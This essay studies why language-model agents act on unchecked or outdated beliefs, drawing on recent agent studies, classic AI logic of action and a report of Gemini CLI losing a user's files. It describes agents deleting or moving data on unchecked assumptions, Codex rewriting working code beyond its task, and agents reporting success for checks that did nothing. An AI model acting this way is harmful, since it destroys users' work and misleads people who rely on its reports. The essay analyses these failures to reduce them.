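# Unverified Preconditions and Stale Beliefs in Language-Model Agents

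## What an agent takes for granted when it acts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text and also takes actions, such as reading files, running commands, changing databases and setting up servers. Nearly all of these actions depend on conditions outside the model. For example, deleting a folder is safe only if nobody needs its contents. Agents sometimes act without checking such conditions, or long after checking them, and some of the resulting losses are publicly known.

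An invented example illustrates most of the problem. A researcher tells an agent to tidy a project folder. The agent lists the folder and gets a dozen names, including `data` and `data_tmp`. It spends twenty minutes renaming files, sorting notes into subfolders and correcting a script. Then it deletes `data_tmp` and reports that it has removed "the temporary copy".

The listing contained only names. `tmp` commonly stands for "temporary", and "copy" is a good guess based on two similar, adjacent names. Whether the researcher has just lost work depends on facts that were not in the listing.

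### The loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent Codex works. The program around the model first puts together a prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn.

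The most general tool is the shell, which accepts typed commands to the operating system. For example, `ls` lists a folder's contents, and `rm -r data_tmp` deletes the folder `data_tmp` and everything in it, usually with no confirmation prompt and no recycle bin to restore it from.

So the model works from text about the folder, and some of that text is old. At twenty past two, the prompt still contains the two o'clock listing, word for word. Codex keeps the old prompt intact at the start of the new one because this saves computation. When the working folder changes during a conversation, Codex adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier message in place. Similarly, when a user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, switches to another branch (a parallel version of the project), the files change but the conversation history stays the same, according to Anthropic's *How Claude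 Code works*. Claude Code does add a note when a file it has read changes on disk, but much of what agents change is not in such files.

The text can also be incomplete. When a successful command in Claude Code prints more than a set limit, the model receives a preview and a file path, according to Anthropic's description of the tools.

Researchers often model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework from decision theory. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) sets it out for language-model agents. At step *t* the environment has a true state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which the agent never sees directly. The agent receives a partial observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and uses it to update a belief state *b<sub>t</sub>*. It chooses its action from *b<sub>t</sub>*, but the action's effect depends on *s<sub>t</sub>*. Most agents have no separately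 programmed *b<sub>t</sub>*; it is implicit in how the model responds to its prompt. "Belief" here means whatever the agent treats as true of the environment in its next action, and doesn't imply consciousness. When the agent deleted `data_tmp` as a copy, it acted on the belief that the contents existed somewhere else.

### Four ways for the deletion to go wrong

Suppose the agent never compared the two folders, and `data_tmp` held the only corrected version of the measurements. The deletion then depended on an unverified precondition, something that had to be true but that the agent assumed without checking, even though it could have checked with one command.

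Now suppose the agent is more careful and compares the folders at 2:01, finding them identical. At 2:12 a colleague saves a correction into `data_tmp`, and at 2:20 the agent deletes the folder. This time the belief was true when the agent formed it but went stale in the check-to-use gap, the interval between checking a condition and acting on it. The command `rm -r` needs only a name, but some tools narrow that gap by design. Claude Code's editing tool, for example, requires the exact passage to be replaced and rejects the edit if that passage is no longer in the file.

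Some definitions of agent error also don't cover the stale case. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks, counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or its current observations. The 2:20 deletion is faithful to all three and conflicts only with the actual state of the folder.

A check can also fail because the agent misreads the result. Suppose an agent compares two folders but misspells one of their names, and has told the shell to discard error messages. The output is empty, just as it would be if the folders were identical. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The maintainers of a software project had moved a folder of tests but left the old test command in the project's notes for agents. Agents ran the command and passed its output through `tail`, which keeps only the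 last lines. Because `tail` itself worked, the shell reported success, although no test had run. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair tested nothing. The printed text did show that no tests had run, and the agents generally tried again, so they mostly just wasted steps.

Agents sometimes barely update their beliefs after a clear result. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent might keep searching for a knife it had just observed on a table. The researchers took 100 cases in which an agent overlooked an observation and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact before the preceding action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. The score was the model's preference for "yes" over "no", minus its preference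 when asked the same question with no history. Before the action, the scores showed no strong belief either way. Once the model had acted, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer, and the observation moved it back only slightly. Success rates rose markedly when the researchers added a plain statement of the true situation, which suggests that these agents could do the task but failed to update their beliefs.

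Finally, even if the two folders are identical and stay identical, the deletion could do damage if a nightly script reads its input from `data_tmp`. The agent would have removed a redundant copy, as it intended, but missed an indirect effect. Xu and Wu (2026) report several examples of this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small programming projects in which the notes for agents specified one coding convention while the existing code used another, and asked agents to add a feature. In 20 of its 80 runs without a corrective instruction, Codex went beyond adding the feature and rewrote working code to fit the notes, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. In one run it replaced a component named `Column` with plain text constants, as the notes specified, which broke the tests because they imported `Column` by name.

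All four stories end with the same command, so a log of commands is not enough to distinguish them. They also need different fixes. Comparing the folders at 2:01 prevents the first loss but does not help with the colleague's correction. A second comparison at 2:20 would catch that correction but still miss the nightly script. No agent can check everything a deletion might depend on.

How do such errors arise, and what reduces them? Are they a new form of AI's old qualification and persistence problems, or ordinary engineering errors that people make too? The qualification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's preconditions in advance, and the persistence problem is that it is hard to decide which facts still hold later.

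### Where an agent's beliefs come from

Before an agent reads any files, it already has beliefs from training about what `tmp` usually means and which options a command usually accepts. *EvoBelief* (2026) treats these beliefs as a general prior, a starting expectation that a particular environment may contradict. In one laboratory, `tmp` might be a colleague's initials. Lin and colleagues point out that developers also change or withdraw tools, while the model's knowledge of them stays fixed in its parameters.

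An agent also takes assumptions from its instructions, which can go out of date. Many projects keep an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that an agent reads at the start of every session. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker over 356 public code repositories with such files and found apparent references to code that no longer existed in 23.0% of them. One author inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were genuine. The checker also misses references that developers added after the first version of a file, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23.0%.

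Agents give these files a lot of weight. In Xu and Wu's projects, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the notes and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the notes. Xu and Wu's explanation is that the notes reach the model as instructions and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that a hostile web page cannot take control of an agent. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%, which fits that explanation. But the result is weaker evidence of false belief than it looks, because "Use print() for progress messages" may be an outdated description of the code or an order to change how the code does this, and a new employee could reasonably take it as an order.

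Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but never went to an outdated code location that their tasks did not require. False information in a file seems to affect agents when their task requires them to use it. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same false information.

Earlier tool output is usually better evidence than training or notes, but some of it goes out of date faster than the rest. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) distinguish facts that the agent's own actions change from facts that may change independently of it. An agent can work out from its own history where it moved the notes, but it can learn little from that history about a colleague's correction at 2:12. Checking again would help, though each check takes a step the agent could have used for the task.

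In a long session, even the output may disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and agent software makes room as the window fills. One method, which Anthropic describes to developers, is to clear old tool results but keep the record that each call happened. An agent could then have a record that it compared two folders but not the result, and would have to run the comparison again to get it. Another method is compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a summary.

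When an agent's history is compacted into a summary, the summariser's inferences look the same as observations. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a task to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen examined summaries from a widely used system on tasks in simulated phone and web applications. Entries that recorded exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, almost always had a source in the environment's output or the previous summary. Up to 67.7% of entries listing remaining work had no such source. Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a particular summary entry, and the environment's output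 supported only 4 of those 29 entries. The failures come from only ten scenarios, so the exact proportion deserves little trust, though the mechanism is clear enough.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how compaction affects an agent's ability to finish a task. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run, had a model shrink the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many steps as the original run had left. Averaged over twelve summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks; with the best of them, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. Shrinking the history to a tenth is severe, and the step limit leaves little room for repeating lost work, so everyday losses are probably smaller. As the interruption came later, the completion rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web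 research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in programming. The agent could reread half-finished code in the files, but what it had learned from web pages existed only in the history.

Stored memory carries beliefs from one session to the next, over weeks or months. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise that a memory no longer holds when nobody has said so outright. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg and asks for a commuting plan. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Agents can also fail to act on the right fact after retrieving it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the current value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. This result doesn't show whether the agents in the other 25 episodes had false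 beliefs about the situation or had correct beliefs and acted against them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) explicitly distinguishes these two cases.

### Production, staging and the missing undo

A wrong belief about a company's database can do more harm than one about a folder of notes, because it can stop everyone at the company from working for the rest of the day. A database is a program that keeps records, such as customers and their orders, for other programs to read and change, and one command can delete a whole table of them. Companies usually run at least two versions of such a system. Customers use the production version, and developers test changes on staging, a separate copy that is more useful the more closely it resembles production. The table names and commands are often identical, and the address may differ by a single word. A command meant for staging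 therefore runs just as well in production, so "this connection leads to staging" becomes a precondition of everything the agent does next.

Access tokens add to the risk. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service in place of a password, and the service carries out any request that a valid token permits. An agent that finds a token in a file can often use it, but can seldom tell from the characters whether it allows reading one table or deleting every server in the account.

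An action is reversible if enough information survives somewhere to restore the earlier state. Claude Code saves a snapshot of a file before its editing tools change it, so a user can go back. According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, the snapshots do not track files that shell commands modify, and they normally miss changes that people make outside the session. In its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic adds that rewinding does not restore deleted folders. The researcher could therefore undo the agent's corrections to the script, but not `rm -r data_tmp`. The snapshots also do not help with databases, deployments or other remote systems.

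Backups can repair some of the damage from a mistaken action. Restoring a database returns it to the moment of the last backup, and every order since then is lost unless another record of it survives. Backups can't undo other actions, such as sending an email. An agent that deletes something because "there is a backup" also relies on another precondition, that the backup exists and is stored where the same command can't reach it.

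## Preconditions and persistence in the logic of action

Researchers encountered the qualification and persistence problems decades before language models, when they tried to build robots that reasoned in formal logic. People wrote facts and general rules as formulas, and the program acted only after deriving from them that the action would work. Few people build agents this way now, but the old papers are unusually clear about what an agent takes for granted, because every assumption had to appear in a formula.

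### Preconditions without end

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered what a program would need to know about boats. He started from the rule that if people get into a boat, the boat goes to the far shore and they get out, then they are on the far shore. This is false as stated, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. Adding those two conditions is not enough, since a critic can always demand another, such as McCarthy's example that no passing hawk may drop a cow pat squarely onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

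In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy returned to the rowboat to illustrate the qualification problem. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. Adding such conditions to a rule for using the boat makes the rule almost impossible to apply, because the program has to establish every one of them before it can conclude anything, and anyone can still think of conditions the rule omits.

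The same thing happens with files. Suppose a programmer wants a rule for when an agent can move a file *x* into a folder *f*. Let *s* be the situation, meaning the complete state of things at one moment. A first attempt might be:

Possible(move(*x*, *f*), *s*) ↔ Exists(*x*, *s*) ∧ Folder(*f*, *s*)

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and", so under this rule the agent can move *x* into *f* exactly when *x* exists and *f* is an existing folder. But the agent also needs permission to change both *f* and the folder that contains *x*. If *f* is on another disk, that disk needs enough free space. There should be no file of the same name in *f*, or the move may overwrite it. On some systems, *x* must not be open in another program. If *x* is itself a folder, *f* must not lie inside it. A network drive must stay connected until the transfer finishes, and nobody else can be renaming *f* during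 the move. With these conditions added, the program has to prove about ten things before it can move a file, and the rule is still false because other conditions could also prevent the move.

One response is to accept rules that are sometimes false. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982), Drew McDermott used the rule that a powder keg explodes after someone lights its fuse. The rule fails if someone cuts the fuse, removes the oxygen or puts the keg in a very strong box. McDermott saw no point in listing all the exceptions and suggested letting rules fail now and then, and correcting them when it matters. That is sensible when failures do little harm, but an agent that corrects its rule after running `rm -r` has already deleted the folder.

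### Assuming that nothing is in the way

McCarthy wanted a principled way to leave the exceptions out. The idea was to replace the endless list with a single condition, that nothing prevents the action:

¬∃*z* Prevents(*z*, move(*x*, *f*), *s*) → In(*x*, *f*, do(move(*x*, *f*), *s*))

The symbols ¬∃*z* mean "there is no *z* such that", the arrow means "if … then", and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Separate rules state the known obstacles to the move, such as a read-only folder or a full disk, so anyone can add another obstacle later without changing the main rule.

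The program still has to establish that nothing prevents the move, and it can't prove that by ordinary deduction. Circumscription fills the gap with a conjecture: the only obstacles are the ones whose existence follows from the known facts. In McCarthy's notation, *A* is the collection of facts and *P* is the property to keep as rare as possible, in this case "prevents the move":

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

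Φ is any candidate definition of *P*, and ∀*x* means "for every *x*". If Φ satisfies everything that the facts require of *P*, and covers nothing outside *P*, then *P* covers nothing outside Φ. *P* therefore covers as little as the facts allow. Suppose the program's facts include that the folder is writable and that the disk has room. Then no rule produces an obstacle, so Φ can be empty, and the program concludes that nothing prevents the move.

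The program might have checked that the disk has room, but McCarthy also allowed it to conjecture such facts by the same method. In an example about moving toy blocks, the program may assume that a block is not too heavy because the known facts would show it if it were. The agent that deleted `data_tmp` in effect reasoned the same way, assuming that if the folder had held anything unique, something would have indicated so. Whether that is reasonable depends on how hard the agent has looked. McCarthy made the same point in an example about boats, writing that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

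In ordinary logic, which is monotonic, new facts never cancel an old conclusion, but under circumscription they can. McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat. A solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. Circumscription rules out the bridge, the leak and the monster because none of them follows from the puzzle and common knowledge. If someone then adds that there is a bridge and that the boat leaks, a program using circumscription has to withdraw its conclusions about both.

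McCarthy considered assigning small probabilities to sea monsters instead, but rejected the idea. People picture the normal crossing without ever thinking of a monster, so they never judge how likely one is.

Puzzles conventionally state everything relevant. On a real river bank, McCarthy wrote, a person would treat a conclusion that relies on this convention only as a hypothesis. A program could act on it immediately or look for more facts first, and McCarthy left it to rules of thumb for each domain to decide when to make such conjectures and when to take them back. He held that successful people and programs, including programs that don't work with formulas, must jump to conclusions. Even a better reasoner would therefore sometimes act on an unchecked assumption, but an agent that deletes a folder on one is wrong to act immediately when checking is easy and the loss would be permanent.

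### What an action leaves alone

After the action, the program has to work out which of its old beliefs still hold. McCarthy wrote in 1977 that the name "frame problem" came from a 1969 paper he wrote with Patrick Hayes. They were trying to prove that one person could reach another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because the premises allowed the caller's telephone to disappear while the caller was reading the phone book. They could add a premise that looking up a number leaves the telephone where it is, but they would need similar premises for every other action and fact.

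To see how many, suppose an agent has five actions and the programmer cares about three facts for each file: which folder it is in, whether it is read-only, and whether its backup is up to date.

| Action | In a given folder | Read-only | Backup up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | may become true or false | no change | no change |
| Lock | no change | becomes true | no change |
| Unlock | no change | becomes false | no change |
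| Edit | no change | no change | becomes false |
| Back up | no change | no change | becomes true |

Each of the fifteen cells needs two statements. For example, backing up a read-only file leaves it read-only, and backing up a file that isn't read-only doesn't make it so. That makes thirty statements about things staying the same. Six of them need an exception for the file the agent is working on. Unlocking one file, for instance, leaves all other read-only files read-only. For *A* actions and *F* facts, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of statements at about 2 × *A* × *F*. With a hundred actions and a thousand kinds of fact, that would be about 200,000.

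Raymond Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a much shorter way to write this down. Reiter's method uses one formula for each kind of fact, called a successor state axiom. For read-only files it is:

ReadOnly(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = lock(*x*) ∨ (ReadOnly(*x*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ unlock(*x*))

The symbol ∨ means "or". After any action, then, a file is read-only exactly when the action locked it, or when it was already read-only and the action didn't unlock it. The general form for a fact *F* is:

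*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*))

Here γ⁺ covers every way for *F* to become true, and γ⁻ every way for it to become false. Moving, editing and backing up don't appear in the axiom for read-only files, so it follows that they don't change whether a file is read-only. Three successor state axioms replace all thirty statements and also describe the effects of the actions.

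The saving comes from the words "exactly when", which turn a list of known causes into a complete list of causes. Andrew Haas had proposed a related idea in 1987. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* illustrates Haas's idea with a robot. If the robot is holding an object in one situation and not in the next, then its action must have been to put the object down. This rule is useful, but it fails if someone else takes the object out of the robot's hand.

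Reiter's subtitle was "a simple solution (sometimes)", and one limitation of the solution is computational. Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor state axioms make the rules short to write, but the program still has to carry each unchanged fact forward through each action, which Thielscher calls the inferential frame problem.

Indirect effects are a more serious difficulty. If an agent moves the folder `notes`, the full address of every file inside it also changes. Working out all such consequences is the ramification problem. In its original form, Reiter's method works for domains where actions have only the direct effects that someone has listed. A programmer can add indirect effects to the lists by hand, but has to think of them first. For example, the nightly script reads its input from `data_tmp`, and a programmer might write an axiom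 for "the script has its input". If the programmer forgot to list deleting the folder as a cause of this becoming false, the program can prove that the script still has its input after `rm -r data_tmp`. An incomplete list of causes is therefore worse than no list, because with no list the program would have left the question open instead of proving something false.

### The gun that unloads itself

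McCarthy had suggested in 1977 that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem. A fact would stay true unless something abnormal happened to it, and circumscription would keep abnormalities to a minimum. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested a version of this idea that McCarthy had worked out by then:

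Holds(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(*f*, *e*, *s*) → Holds(*f*, do(*e*, *s*))

If fact *f* holds in situation *s*, and event *e* is not abnormal with respect to *f*, then *f* still holds after *e*. This rule seems to remove the need to list the facts that each event leaves unchanged.

Their test case became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a living person. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and firing a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to being alive. Waiting has no listed effects. The obvious conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the person dies. This story contains one abnormality, the shot ending the person's life.

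But the axioms also permit a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the shot does no harm. This story also contains one abnormality, which is that the gun does not stay loaded during the wait. Removing the abnormality from either story would violate an axiom, so both count as minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that are true in both, so the program cannot determine whether the person is alive or dead at the end.

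Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other leading systems of default reasoning, one of them McDermott's own. They traced it to the direction of the reasoning. Someone who starts at the beginning and assumes as little change as possible at each step concludes, as expected, that the person dies. Someone who works backwards from the end can assume that the person survives the shot, and then infer that the gun must have been empty.

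Several researchers proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham preferred stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Henry Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, got the expected answer with a generalised form of circumscription. Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed by the new versions of circumscription. They argued that the preference for late abnormalities is the real theory of reasoning, and that researchers have to justify it separately before encoding it in an axiom. Their complaint seems fair, because "assume that nothing changes" doesn't specify which change to accept when some change is unavoidable.

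Successor state axioms avoid the problem. If waiting isn't listed among the actions that unload a gun, the gun stays loaded and the person dies. But the gun would also stay loaded through a ten-year wait. Hanks and McDermott noted in passing that their own preferred rule had this limitation, since it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded if several years went by between the wait and the shot.

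### Beliefs that expire

McDermott's 1982 paper on temporal logic starts with the complaint that AI programs did not distinguish correcting a mistaken belief from updating an outdated one, since they deleted the old formula in both cases. The difference matters for everything the program concluded from the belief. Suppose an agent releases software at 2:05 because it believes that the tests pass, and learns at 2:20 that they fail. The release is faulty if the belief was always wrong, but fine if a colleague broke the tests at 2:12.

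McDermott dealt with outdated beliefs by giving facts lifetimes. A fact persists from a situation with lifetime *r* if it stays true until *r* has passed or until something ends it, and the program assumes that nothing has ended it unless it can derive otherwise. A boulder's location has a lifetime of many years, while a cat's has a lifetime of minutes if the cat is asleep and seconds if it is awake. The fact that a stove burner is on has a lifetime of 24 hours, because by then somebody will have turned it off or the house will have burned down. After its lifetime runs out, a fact may still be true, but the program can no longer assume that it is, because "we simply lose information after that point," as McDermott put it.

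The lifetime starts at the observation. If the rule were that a boulder in a place at any moment will be there for another fifty years, the program could apply it again at the end of the fifty years, and so on forever, and it could do the same with the cat. Similarly, an agent that rereads an old listing in its prompt learns nothing new about the folder.

Some of McDermott's colleagues suggested dropping lifetimes, since an unattended burner would stay on. McDermott kept them mainly because an observer who goes long enough without checking something has usually lost track of it. But the paper explicitly neglects changes made by other agents, which are the main concern with a shared folder.

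A fixed lifetime is also rather crude, since the program relies on the fact completely until the deadline and not at all afterwards. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) instead uses a probability that falls gradually with time. Suppose a fact changes on average once in 100 minutes and is equally likely to change in any minute. If we divide 30 minutes into *n* short steps, the chance of a change in each step is about 0.3/*n*, so the chance of no change in the whole period is about (1 − 0.3/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the steps get shorter, this approaches *e*<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 0.74. In general, the chance that a fact has held for a time *t* is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, where λ is the rate of change, here 1/100 per minute.

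If an agent checked such a fact half an hour ago, there is therefore roughly a one in four chance that it has changed since. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent would have to check again about every five minutes. The risk grows with the number of preconditions. If a command depends on ten independent facts of this kind, all checked five minutes ago, the chance that none has changed is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.61.

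Dean and Kanazawa had in mind a robot foreman in charge of loading trucks. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, which leaves about 81% after an hour and 44% after four hours. If the robot doesn't know exactly when the truck arrived, it averages over the possible arrival times:

*P*(*t*) = ∫<sub>−∞</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *f*(*z*) *e*<sup>−λ(*t*−*z*)</sup> d*z*

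Here *f*(*z*) is how likely the truck was to arrive at time *z*, and the exponential is the chance that it has stayed since then.

The main advantage of this approach is that the program doesn't need a list of the events that could make a fact false. In Dean and Kanazawa's example, a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure that it won't be there on the next ride, without any idea who will take it or when. This answers part of McCarthy's objection to probabilities, since the program needs only a record of how long newspapers usually last on trains.

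The program has to keep checking facts to build that record. If it has seen one kind of fact last for 10, 30, 60 and 200 minutes, its estimated probability that a new instance still holds starts at 100% and drops by 25 percentage points at each of those times. Four observations give a poor estimate, and an agent new to a company's systems starts with none.

Assuming a constant rate is another weak point, because a colleague who edits files all morning and goes home at five doesn't produce changes at a steady rate. Dean and Kanazawa knew of such cases and mention drivers who behave differently around lunch, and a closing announcement that sends a number of them away at once. A program can include such events separately, but then it tends to count the same departures twice, once in the event and once in the general decay. The figure of 0.74 is therefore better treated as a reason to look again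 than as a measurement of how safe it is to act.

### Looking again while the plan runs

Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could already check its progress in the early 1970s. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe how a program called STRIPS made the robot's plans and another, called PLANEX, supervised their execution. For each action, STRIPS had a list of the preconditions, the facts the action made true and the facts it made false. It treated all other facts as unchanged, which is a simple way round the frame problem.

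*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, a program that carried out STRIPS plans, which are sequences of actions. PLANEX executed only the steps that were still necessary and repeated steps when it had to. For each point in the plan, it had a set of conditions under which the remaining steps would achieve the goal. After every action, it looked for the latest point whose conditions all held and continued from there.

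For example, an agent that wants to archive `data_tmp` might plan to create a folder `archive`, copy `data_tmp` into it, and delete the original.

- The deletion alone is enough if `archive` already contains a complete copy.
- Copying and then deleting is enough if `archive` exists and `data_tmp` is still in place.
- Otherwise, the agent needs all three steps, and `data_tmp` must still be in place.

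If a network fault interrupts the copying, the condition for moving on to the deletion is false, so the agent copies again. If a colleague has already created `archive`, the agent skips the first step. Unlike many real scripts, the agent is guaranteed to reach the deletion only when the copy exists.

But PLANEX compared these conditions with the robot's internal model of the world, which *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* distinguishes from the external world. If someone removes the copy from `archive` and nothing updates the model, the check still succeeds and the agent deletes the only remaining version. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) describes a later system that could revise its plans when something unexpected happened, but assumed that new information arrived as logical statements. Someone or something had to turn raw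 observations into those statements correctly. The agent that took an empty output to mean that two folders were identical failed at this step.

To plan its own checks, a program must represent what it doesn't know. In the 1990s, Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended Reiter's axioms to do this. They represented an agent's knowledge as a set of candidate situations consistent with what it has learned so far. The agent knows a fact if it is true in every candidate. An ordinary action, such as moving a file, updates every candidate. A sensing action, such as comparing two folders, does not change the folders but eliminates every candidate in which the comparison would have given a different result.

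Suppose the agent doesn't know whether `data` and `data_tmp` are identical, or whether a nightly script reads `data_tmp`. There are then four candidate states. The agent compares the folders and finds them identical, which leaves two. Deleting `data_tmp` is safe in only one of these, so the agent doesn't yet know that the deletion is safe. A planner that requires this knowledge would add another sensing action, perhaps a search through the scripts for the folder's name.

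Scherl and Levesque gave knowledge its own successor state axiom, so what the agent learns stays known until an action in the model changes it. This works well as long as the model includes everything that happens. If it leaves out the colleague's correction at 2:12, the folders are still identical in every candidate at 2:20, and the agent "knows" something false. If the agent then compares the folders again and finds a difference, it has to eliminate every remaining candidate. The theory has no sensible way to continue from there, even though the agent was right to check again.

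### What the axioms leave to people

Brachman and Levesque ask what would count as a solution to the frame problem, supposing that someone has already written down all the effects of all the actions. Reiter's axioms, PLANEX's conditions and Scherl and Levesque's candidates all depend on this kind of work. In the last example, the agent could consider the nightly script only because someone had included scripts in the model. Circumscription reduces the work, since nobody has to write down that there are no sea monsters. But the program can't take account of a read-only folder until someone has written the rule that a read-only folder prevents a move.

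These methods also work best when the model includes every source of change. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson acknowledged that most research up to then had concerned single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. A programmer can include a colleague's edits as actions in the logic, but the agent still has to find out that they happened. In 1977, McCarthy thought that reasoning about simultaneous events was probably the hardest unsolved problem about knowledge in AI, and he doubted that a robot would often have a precise description of the other processes around it. Dean and Kanazawa's curves come closest to working without such a description, because a single rate can stand for all the unknown causes of a change, but someone still has to choose which facts get a curve.

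Nobody writes axioms for a language-model agent, so there is no list of formulas to check for a missing condition. People usually discover one from what the agent does. Researchers disagree about whether the old problems carry over to these agents.

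## Case reports: Gemini CLI's lost files and the DataTalks.Club infrastructure

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He was a product lead at the security company Cyware and not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* (2025). He asked the agent to move some files into a new folder, and the files vanished. Gupta concluded that the agent had relied on a precondition it never checked, that the new folder existed. He was probably right about that, but his explanation of what happened to the files is probably wrong.

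### A folder that may not have existed

Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the current folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". A Hacker News discussion of his account and the agent's output, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* (2025), preserves most of the commands.

The agent tried the renaming first. This failed, and the agent wrote that it apparently couldn't rename the folder it was working in and would try a different approach. It then ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, with the target `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new folder would sit next to the current one. Gupta may have wanted it inside the current one, since the request allows either reading. The next command was:

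`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

In this command, the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder but not the subfolders. The agent found the subfolders still in place, which it apparently hadn't expected, and tried to move them separately. Later it couldn't find any of the files. It told Gupta that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the moves as successful, and that the files were now in "an unknown location".

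Gupta attributed the failure to a missing read-after-write check. After running `mkdir`, the agent should have listed the parent folder to confirm that the new folder was there before moving anything. It did change course after the renaming failed, so it could respond to a failure it detected. But it treated the intended effect of `mkdir` as the actual one, much as STRIPS added an action's listed effects to its model of the world.

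Checking may have been harder than it sounds. The agent wrote several times that it could see and change only what was inside the project folder, but, as a commenter called clippyplz pointed out, it would still run shell commands aimed outside that folder. Such an agent can try to modify folders that its file-reading tools can't inspect.

### Where did the files go?

Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about how Windows commands work, wrote the technical analysis with the help of AI, and invited experts to correct it. If the target of `move` isn't an existing folder, the command renames the file to the target's name. According to the analysis, the first file would therefore have become a file called "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this claim, qualified with "allegedly".

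The first half, the renaming, is correct for a single file. The tldr page *move*, from a community guide to commands, describes the same behavior in Command Prompt, the older of the two standard Windows shells. Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's documentation for the overwriting, but commenters who looked there couldn't find it. Microsoft states that `move` asks for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless the command runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands).

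A commenter, layer8, thought the agent's software might use batch scripts but said the explanation still failed, because `move` stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when several files have a single target that isn't a folder. Another commenter, llm_nerd, said Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. The two accounts contradict each other, but under either one, the files wouldn't overwrite each other one after another.

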